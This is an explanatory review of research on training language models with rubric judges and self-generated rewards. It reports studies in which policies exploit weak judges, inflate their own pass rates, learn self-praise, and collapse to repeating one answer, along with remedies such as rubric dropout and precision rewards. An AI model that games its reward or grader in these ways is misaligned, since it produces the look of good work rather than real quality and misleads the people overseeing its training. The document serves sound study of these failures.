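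Companies now use rubrics for tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has stopped using reward models that return a single number. For hard-to-verify tasks, it uses rubrics and a judge that can reason before scoring, though this judge shares its weights with the policy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also use rubric-like criteria, and notes that developers often document the practice only partly. Other methods keep the judge separate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a judge to match the median verdicts of several frontier models before using it to train a policy.

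### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They ran the experiment once on about 12,500 medical questions and once on about 19,800 science questions, and kept all other settings the same.

A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and had no part in training. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

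Every 25 training steps, they tested the policy on 300 questions per field and calculated an exploitation rate. This looks only at criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous test:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

| Training judge | Field | Exploitation rate during training |
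|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The problem also occurred in larger models. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

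The rate probably understates false credit, because a single panel model can prevent a criterion from counting as rejected. But the rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes. If a policy newly meets ten criteria and gets false credit for six others, all of equal weight, the rate is 38%. If it later newly meets only four and again gets false credit for six, the rate is 60%. Part of the rise may therefore come from the policy making fewer real improvements.

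The panel's scores suggest that progress stopped. In medicine, under the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score did not peak until about the end of training, so it did not show that progress had stopped.

The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. When the weak judge supplied the reward, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the gain, but it is about a fifth by the scores they list. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak judge still produced about 60% of the strong judge's final gain.

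The two judges differed much less in how well they agreed with human experts on answers from older models. On a 100-point scale that combines performance on passes and fails, GPT-OSS-120B and each panel model scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The training results were very different even though the judges were only four to six points apart on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

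### Three ways to get credit for an unmet criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. One of their rubric criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A few invented answers can illustrate what went wrong.

In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might compare the two increases without mentioning that the blood becomes diluted. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied. For example, it might credit an answer with explaining why pregnancy dilutes the blood when the answer had only stated that it does. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related point, such as a general remark that pregnancy changes the blood, in place of the required one.

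The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types of false credit occurred in almost the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. The judges seem to have the same weaknesses, although the strong judge makes these errors less often. All three types reward a policy for touching on many topics without dealing with any of them fully.

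### Why a cheap judge can be good enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that training with a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using judges from a set of 12, and had three frontier models score the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models.

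In one comparison, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as judge scored 0.37 on HealthBench, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Agreement is measured one criterion at a time on a fixed set of answers. GRPO instead learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and those answers change as the policy learns. Many of a judge's errors can therefore be harmless in training, while even a few can do harm if the policy learns to exploit them.

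These results conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than they seem to, because a cheap judge isn't necessarily a weak one. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the 12 judges, and training with a weak judge, LFM2 24B, left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Because the frontier models also used rubrics to score the policies, we can't tell from this study whether the rubrics themselves rewarded the wrong behavior.

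### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. The 16 criteria require a brief answer, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. A judge that applied this rubric perfectly would reward an answer that few parents would want.

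The rubric comes from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues also used RubricHub, and to separate bad rubrics from bad judging, they compared the untrained policy's medical answers with those of the policy trained by the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not.

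| Average rating without a rubric, from 1 to 7 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for including something, and only 9% penalizes errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 43%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

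Only AI models compared these answers. In the comparison without rubrics, the models were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes what the trained policy does badly, so different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained policy. The overall rating also fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

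Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, provide more direct evidence by changing the reward while keeping the same training judge. The usual reward measures recall, the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. They added precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined the two as

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

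where a larger β gives recall more influence. With β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.3 gets 0.44, while one with 0.7 for both gets 0.7. Recall alone would favor the bloated answer.

After training on recall alone, the policy won only 10.6% of comparisons with its untrained version on medical questions. After training with the combined reward, it won 68.0% and met a similar share of the criteria. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues used, which favor the qualities that precision rewards. But Ryu and colleagues report that the policy trained with the combined reward also beat the untrained one under other instructions.

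Adding a check to the reward can also make reward hacking worse if the policy can pass the check easily. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. They rewarded answers for containing keywords meant to show that the model had used the image, but a policy can name likely objects without basing its answer on the picture. The added reward raised the share of answers that exploited the reward by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points across all four model sizes.

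### Dropping part of the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues wanted to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. If the same criteria count at every step, a shortcut that satisfies one of them is always rewarded. Their method, rubric dropout, randomly drops some criteria at each step, typically 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

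On average, dropout only shrinks each response's lead over its group, and GRPO's rescaling largely undoes that. The difference is the added noise. If the training drops each criterion with probability f, the variance of a response's lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ(wₖδₖ)²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the response's result on it is above or below the group's average. A response that leads by 4 on one criterion contributes 16 to the sum. A response that leads by 1 on each of four criteria has the same total lead but contributes only 4. Dropout therefore makes the reward less reliable for a response that depends on one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as a proven explanation.

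GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training of the Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their answers to separate test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Score | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | Best | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | Late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
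| ResearchQA (science) | Best | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| ResearchQA (science) | Late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peak scores are similar with and without dropout, so a team that knew when to stop training would gain little from it. A measure that Mahmoud and colleagues calculate from the policy's probabilities may help a team decide when to stop. Dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

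A variant drops similar criteria together. If three criteria test for the same requirement, dropping each one independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a group removes them half the time. In the reported comparisons, the variant raised scores late in training by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The exception is ordinary 50% dropout on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues ran twice. The late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, a difference about as large as the gains reported in this setting. Without dropout, the score was 23.2. The reported 3-point gain from dropout uses the higher run, and the reported 2.8-point advantage of block dropout over ordinary dropout uses the lower one. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, but it also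 depends on one run.

### Can a fixed bias make two score curves diverge?

Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. They argue that a fixed bias would shift all of a judge's scores by a constant amount, so it couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise.

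That is true if a judge adds the same amount to every answer, but not if the bias depends on the kind of answer, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that long, formulaic answers grow from 10% to 90% of a policy's output, and that the training judge always scores them 0.2 too high and the reference judge 0.2 too low. If true quality rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the training judge's average rises from 0.52 to 0.78, while the reference judge's falls from 0.48 to 0.42. The curves diverge even though the answers have improved and neither judge has changed.

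The opposite mistake is also possible. If both judges score such answers 0.2 too high and true quality falls from 0.50 to 0.45, both judges' average scores rise from 0.52 to 0.63. The curves don't diverge even though the policy is exploiting the judges.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a bias of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself, and also tracked the score without the bonus. The rule never changed, but in six of eight settings the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Ordinary training raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bias here was in the training judge, where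 divergence is a sign of real hacking. The experiment didn't test a biased reference judge, which could cause a false alarm.

The time before hacking began varied widely. On instruction-following tasks, it began after 116 steps when the bonus went to certain words and after 478 when it went to self-praise. Early in training, answers with the rewarded words were slightly more likely to be good, while self-praising answers were less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training therefore spread the words but not the self-praise. A short trial run could miss a blind spot that takes longer to exploit.

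Late in training without dropout, answers from the policies that Yang and colleagues trained consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The large decline in science is therefore probably real, even if Sonnet's scores misstate its size. The medical decline is only about three points, so a change in Sonnet's errors could explain a larger share of it.

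## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

When developers train a model on its own verdicts, it becomes more confident in the answers it already prefers. That raises its accuracy where the preferred answer is right and makes its mistakes more consistent elsewhere. If training goes on long enough, the model can end up giving the same answer to almost every question.

### Three ways for a model to reward itself

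In self-rewarding training, the model being trained supplies its own reward through grading, voting or confidence. In grading, it writes several answers to a question and then scores each one under a grading prompt. In voting, it answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. A confidence reward is based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words as it wrote them, and higher probabilities earn a higher reward.

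Voting suits questions with short final answers, such as numbers, because a program has to recognize when two answers agree. Grading and confidence also work for essays and advice.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the paper that gave this kind of training its name, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write responses to instructions and grade them. They then trained it on its own preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly. After three rounds, the model outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and it had also become better at judging.

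A language model also produces the leaderboard's verdicts, so the result shows that another judge preferred the responses, not that people did. We also can't infer much from three rounds about what longer training would do. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states that such methods perform poorly on mathematics.

### Do judges favor their own writing?

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate text from its own model family more highly than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Human annotators had chosen the better response in each pair or declared a tie. The study tested whether judges chose responses from their own family more often than the annotators and unrelated judges did.

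In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored that model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest bias was GPT-5's preference for responses from an early GPT-4. But judges didn't always favor models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own. The bias averaged 5.7 points for overall quality but only 1.7 for safety. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may differ for the newest models.

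A judge's bias toward its own general style probably matters less than expected in self-rewarding training. The same model writes all the candidates, so they all get the same bonus for style, which cancels out when they are compared. The bonus does distort comparisons with other models. Within training, the risk is that the judge scores some of the model's answers above others for the wrong reasons.

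Asking the judge to explain its verdicts isn't a reliable safeguard. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations without seeing the responses. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human preference, its explanation clearly supported that verdict 87% of the time.

### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan and colleagues, who named the self-confirming loop, use three measures to describe how a model comes to reward its own confident mistakes. Suppose the policy writes G answers to a question. Let rᵢ be the reward that answer i receives, rᵢ* the reward it would get from an answer key, and r̃ᵢ the reward that the policy's own answers alone would give it. Then

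noise = (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|

coupling = 1 − (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|

skew = U/O − a/(1 − a).

Here U is the total under-reward, O is the total over-reward, and a is the share of answers that are correct. The term a/(1 − a) is the ratio we'd expect if errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers. A negative skew means the errors lean toward over-reward.

Suppose 10 of 16 answers share one wrong result, 4 are right, and 2 share another wrong result. Majority voting gives the 10 matching answers a reward of 1 when they should get 0, and the 4 right answers a reward of 0 when they should get 1. As a result, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.875.

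A softer alternative, the frequency reward, scores each answer by the share of answers that agree with it. The ten wrong answers then get 0.625, the four right ones 0.25 and the last two 0.125. The errors add up to 9.5, so the noise, or average error per answer, is 0.594.

The lower noise makes little difference to training here, because both rewards push the policy toward the same wrong answer almost equally hard. After GRPO rescales the rewards within the group, the ten wrong answers get +0.77 under majority voting and +0.76 under the frequency reward, while the right answers get −1.29 and −1.07.

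Both rewards have a coupling of 1, the maximum, because they depend only on the policy's own answers. If the reward were an answer key, coupling in this example would be 0.125.

Skew is harder to interpret. Under majority voting, the ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 4/10, or 0.40, and the expected ratio is 4/12, or 0.33. The skew is +0.07, which indicates a slight lean toward under-reward, even though ten answers got too much reward and only four got too little. Suppose the model also answers a second question correctly all 16 times. The vote makes no errors on that question, so the ratio stays at 0.40, but 20 of the 32 answers are now correct, which raises the expected ratio to 20/12, or 1.67. The skew across both questions is −1.27. When a model is right about most questions, skew can therefore indicate strong over-reward overall without indicating it on any single question.

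### Which errors do the damage?

To separate the three factors, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. They started with correct rewards and then added errors, varying one measure at a time.

More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding wrong answers did more harm than under-rewarding right ones, because it pushes the model in the wrong direction instead of just weakening the push toward right answers. Closer coupling helped when the majority vote was right, but strengthened the wrong updates when it wasn't.

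Another test trained the model by majority vote but used the answer key to correct some of the rewards. Without corrections, the final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting 10% of the rewards that were too high raised it to 66.6%, correcting half of them raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every reward that was too low raised it to only 74.8%.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because over-rewards outnumber under-rewards whenever the majority is wrong. But the 16 answers show why the type of repair matters. If we repair the over-rewards, all 16 answers get 0, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. If we repair the under-rewards, the ten wrong answers and the four right ones all get 1, so training still favors the wrong answer.

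The next table compares complete training runs that used the different rewards. The arithmetic results are for the small Qwen model, and the competition results are averages over six mathematics tests for a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Arithmetic: average accuracy | Arithmetic: solved at least once in 16 tries | Competition mathematics: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 89.2% | 25.7% |
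| Answer key | 93.2% | 95.5% | 38.9% |
| Grading | 48.3% | 70.6% | 13.4% |
| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% | 33.0% |
| Frequency | 56.9% | 62.6% | 27.1% |
| Confidence | 60.4% | 61.5% | 33.7% |

On arithmetic, every form of self-reward raised the average accuracy but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once. To see how both can happen, suppose a model is right on 80% of its tries for 60% of the questions, and on 10% of its tries for the rest, where its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 52%, and with 16 tries it solves about 93% of the questions at least once. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the first group right every time and the rest wrong every time, so both figures become 60%.

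Grading roughly halved accuracy on competition mathematics. But when Tan and colleagues trained a different Qwen model on questions from many subjects, grading raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 48.7% to 52.8%. To counter the loop, they draw the vote from several policies instead of one.

### When the pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't

Zhou examined grading more closely, using the school-level word problems in GSM8K. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the model's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but its accuracy was still about 0.20.

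Zhou kept accuracy this low on purpose by turning off the policy's reasoning and asking for a short structured answer. A policy that makes many mistakes gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason. The judge also had little room to reason, with at most 256 tokens for each verdict.

Before training, the judge passed 72% of answers when only 21% were right, a judge–truth gap of 0.51. Training added 0.23, bringing the gap to 0.735. The gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, which was 0.79 before training. In the run with the least inflation, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

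The new false positives were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, with wrong arithmetic rather than obvious tricks. Judges from other companies also accepted them, but the Qwen model rejected almost all of them when it had to commit to its own answer before grading.

Zhou repeated the training with exact answers as the reward to check whether DPO itself had caused the inflation. The gap changed by less than 0.01, which suggests the judge's verdicts were the cause. Accuracy rose by only 0.03, so with reasoning turned off, the model learned very little even from a perfect reward. The flat accuracy under self-reward is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn from self-reward.

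When the policy could reason, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the gap was −0.04. These gaps were small because wrong answers were rare. In one of the tests with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

Low accuracy doesn't always lead to an inflated pass rate. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy barely changed, but in the other two the pass rate didn't rise. Llama 3.1 8B also showed a weaker effect than Qwen, probably because it judged its own answers more strictly, accepting only 13% of its wrong ones at the start.

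A test on programming problems avoids the main objection to these results, because the policy reasoned normally and there was no training. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, judged them, and kept one that it had accepted. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking a single one raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%. This model is tiny by current standards, and stronger models would solve many more of these problems. The same gap could still appear on harder tasks, where they are often wrong.

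### How majority voting rises and then collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training long enough to see what happens after the early gains. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B generate 32 answers to each question and rewarded each answer that matched the majority. They measured accuracy on competition problems outside the training data.

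With two of the three training sets, accuracy roughly doubled and matched the best results from training with an answer key. With the third, a harder set called DAPO that has about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of the level that training with an answer key eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

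When answers are rewarded for matching the model's own majority vote, a model that answers 7 to every question earns the maximum reward of 1 each time, because every vote is unanimous. Early in training, the model can raise its reward by reasoning more reliably, because right answers tend to agree with each other. Later, it may be easier to ignore the question and give the same answer every time. This collapse also occurred on one of the easier training sets after more than two passes through the data.

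Training on only 30 problems did not collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so all its answers earned the same reward and it had nothing left to learn. With a large training set, the model's answers keep disagreeing on new questions, so training constantly pushes the model towards a shortcut.

They tested three ways to avoid the collapse:

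- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so an answer key for 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the votes.** They collected the majority answers once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. A model that answers 7 to everything gains nothing here, because most of the stored answers aren't 7.
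- **Using easier problems.** Training on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most kept improving accuracy over three passes. It reached about the same level as training on the full set with an answer key.

Fixing the votes keeps the judge from changing during training. The stored answers still contain the original model's mistakes, but the policy can no longer change those answers.

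The problem persists in newer work. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes similar collapses in other kinds of training without labels, and cites a study of code in which stopping early recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero extends self-reward to the training questions. Two copies of a model, the Challenger and the Solver, take turns in training. The Challenger writes questions and is rewarded most for those on which half of the Solver's answers agree. The Solver then trains on its own majority answers to those questions.

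*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds. After that, performance typically stalled or fell back toward its starting level. The paper attributes this to repetitive questions. R-Zero penalizes only similar wording within the current batch, so the Challenger can bring back questions from earlier batches or reword the same problem, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

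Their version keeps a record of earlier questions and compares questions by the programs needed to solve them instead of by their wording. The average rose to 52.6% after five rounds, even though majority votes still supplied the answers. This suggests that wrong majority answers weren't what stopped R-Zero from improving, at least at this early stage. But the Solver trained for only 75 steps over those five rounds, far fewer than the 400 or more that Shafayat and colleagues ran before performance peaked in their hardest case. The researchers who made this diagnosis were also presenting a competing method.

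The two studies differ on which questions are useful. R-Zero selects questions that split the vote, since those are at the limit of what the Solver can do. The majority answer is also least reliable on these questions. Shafayat and colleagues had their most lasting success with questions on which the votes mostly agreed.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds of self-reward can succeed even from a poor starting model. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The result depends on an unusual definition of success, under which training succeeds on a prompt if the final model gives its own most likely response, correct or not, a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is small.

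They measure the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is 10% for every prompt, κ₀ is 10. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which training hasn't succeeded is at most of the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model ever gives to its most likely response, and γ measures that response's smallest lead over the runner-up. The starting model appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with each round. One round may not make a model confident if it spreads its probability over many responses, but repeated rounds do. The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the type of model can represent the ideal result of each update.

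Training can do very well by the theorem's standard while making the right answer less likely, as the 16 answers show. If each distinct answer is treated as a single response, the leading wrong answer starts with a probability of 62.5%, the right answer with 25% and the remaining answer with 12.5%. When the reward and the penalty for moving away from the current model have equal weight, the ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. After one round, the leading wrong answer has a probability of 83% and the right answer 13%. After two rounds, the probabilities are 97% and 2.5%.

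If the right answer had started at 62.5%, the same calculation would have raised it to 97%. Fu and colleagues' proof shows that repeated self-reward makes an uncertain model confident, which helps only when the answers it favors are right. They also suggest that repeated self-reward protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but their proof doesn't show that.

That condition often holds, which explains much of the success of self-rewarding training. The theorem doesn't contradict Zhou's results, because Zhou deliberately created a policy whose answers were usually wrong and measured correctness, while Fu and colleagues measured confidence.

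Some gains go beyond making the model more decisive. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on unlabeled test questions modestly improved the accuracy of majority votes over 32 answers. Making the model give its most common answer to each question more often couldn't do that, because the majority answer would stay the same. The model must have learned something on some questions that helped it with others.

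Other recent systems have also improved over several rounds. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a geospatial reasoning model without labels, and its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth. Progress was slowing by then, but continued in a separate experiment that kept adding data. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) used a small share of labeled data alongside the model's own answers, and the model's labels became more accurate over three rounds.

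### Imitation and preference

A model can also train on its own outputs without judging them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training strengthens a model's existing tendencies. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

Researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity. Each model then wrote training data for the next, a fresh copy of the original model that was trained to imitate that data. In most runs, the trait stayed about as strong or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of replies to users, the trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

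The exceptions were also hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated the later rounds of some runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. Superstitious optimism grew in none of ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of ten. When traits grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Preference training gave a different result. In each round, DPO trained the model to prefer the latest model's responses to the original model's. Traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's model, and the text often stayed fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

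Imitation gives the next model a target to copy, and the copy is usually no stronger than the target. Preference training instead pushes the next model away from the original model and toward the latest one. If the weights carry over, each round moves the model further in that direction. Self-rewarding training usually uses preferences and continues from the latest weights, so the finding that repeated finetuning mostly changes nothing is weak evidence that self-rewarding training will also change little.

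The comparison has limits. Roe and colleagues studied personality traits instead of wrong answers, used small datasets, and scored the traits with GPT-4o-mini. Their preference experiment also used a rule that the latest model always wins, whereas a self-rewarding model can reject its own worst outputs. Restarting from the original weights might also slow the growth of a blind spot in self-rewarding training, but their experiments didn't test this.

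## Does retraining the judge correct its errors or settle them?

Retraining can correct a judge's errors about the outputs a policy currently produces, provided reliable labels for those outputs come from outside the loop. It does much less to correct errors about outputs the policy has stopped producing, because the new data contain no evidence about them. If the labels come from the loop itself, retraining may only make the judge and the policy agree more.

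### When retraining has nothing left to change

A model's predictions can change the data it later learns from. When a video site predicts that people will like a video, it shows the video prominently, and more people watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) defines two ways in which a model can be the best choice when this happens. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using model θ, and let L(θ′, D) be the average error of model θ′ on data D.

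- Model θ is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on its own data, so that no θ′ makes L(θ′, D(θ)) smaller. Retraining would return the same model.
- Model θ is performatively optimal if no θ′ makes L(θ′, D(θ′)) smaller. Here each rival faces the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same algebra fits the video site. Suppose that 70% of viewers finish a comedy when the site predicts 50%, and that each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the actual rate by 0.2 points. Documentaries respond to predictions in the same way, but only 30% of viewers finish one when the site predicts 50%. If the site starts by predicting 50% and keeps retraining, its predictions for comedies go from 50% to 70%, 74% and 74.8%, and approach 75%. When the site predicts 75%, 75% of viewers finish, so the model is stable.

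It is not optimal, though. If the site predicted 83.3%, about 76.7% of viewers would finish, so the prediction would be almost 7 points too high. Yet the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) therefore distinguish learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which pushes the data towards something easier to predict. A judge could also lower its error by steering, if it rewarded outputs that are easy to score. So performative optimality isn't the right goal for a judge either. Users need the judge to be accurate about outputs the policy could produce, including those it doesn't produce now.

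Retraining may not even produce a stable judge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the error is a smooth, strongly convex function of the model's settings (roughly, shaped like a bowl). Neural networks generally don't have such an error function, so for most judges the theory describes what may happen but doesn't guarantee it.

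### Errors about outputs that no longer appear

Suppose a judge predicts that 80% of long solutions and 40% of short ones will be correct. Its estimate for long solutions is accurate, but 90% of the short ones would be correct. A policy trained against this judge soon produces only long solutions. The developers then correctly label 1,000 new outputs and find that 80% are correct, as the judge predicted. Because none of these outputs are short, the labels used for retraining provide no evidence that the judge's estimate for short solutions is wrong.

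Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Developers can test for stability by collecting new data, fitting a new model and checking whether it does better than the current one. This doesn't test whether the current model is optimal, because the data don't show what would have happened under a different model.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) describe a similar idea from game theory in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. The players may still be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. However often they repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

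Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that some false beliefs are easier to discover than others. A government that wrongly believes a bad policy would work may try it and find out, but one that wrongly believes a good policy would fail never tries it. Similarly, outputs that a judge overrates become common, so labelers see them, while outputs that it underrates disappear. Retraining with outside labels should therefore be better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. This requires labels that reveal the error, which self-play results in Go often failed to do because both players misjudged the same positions.

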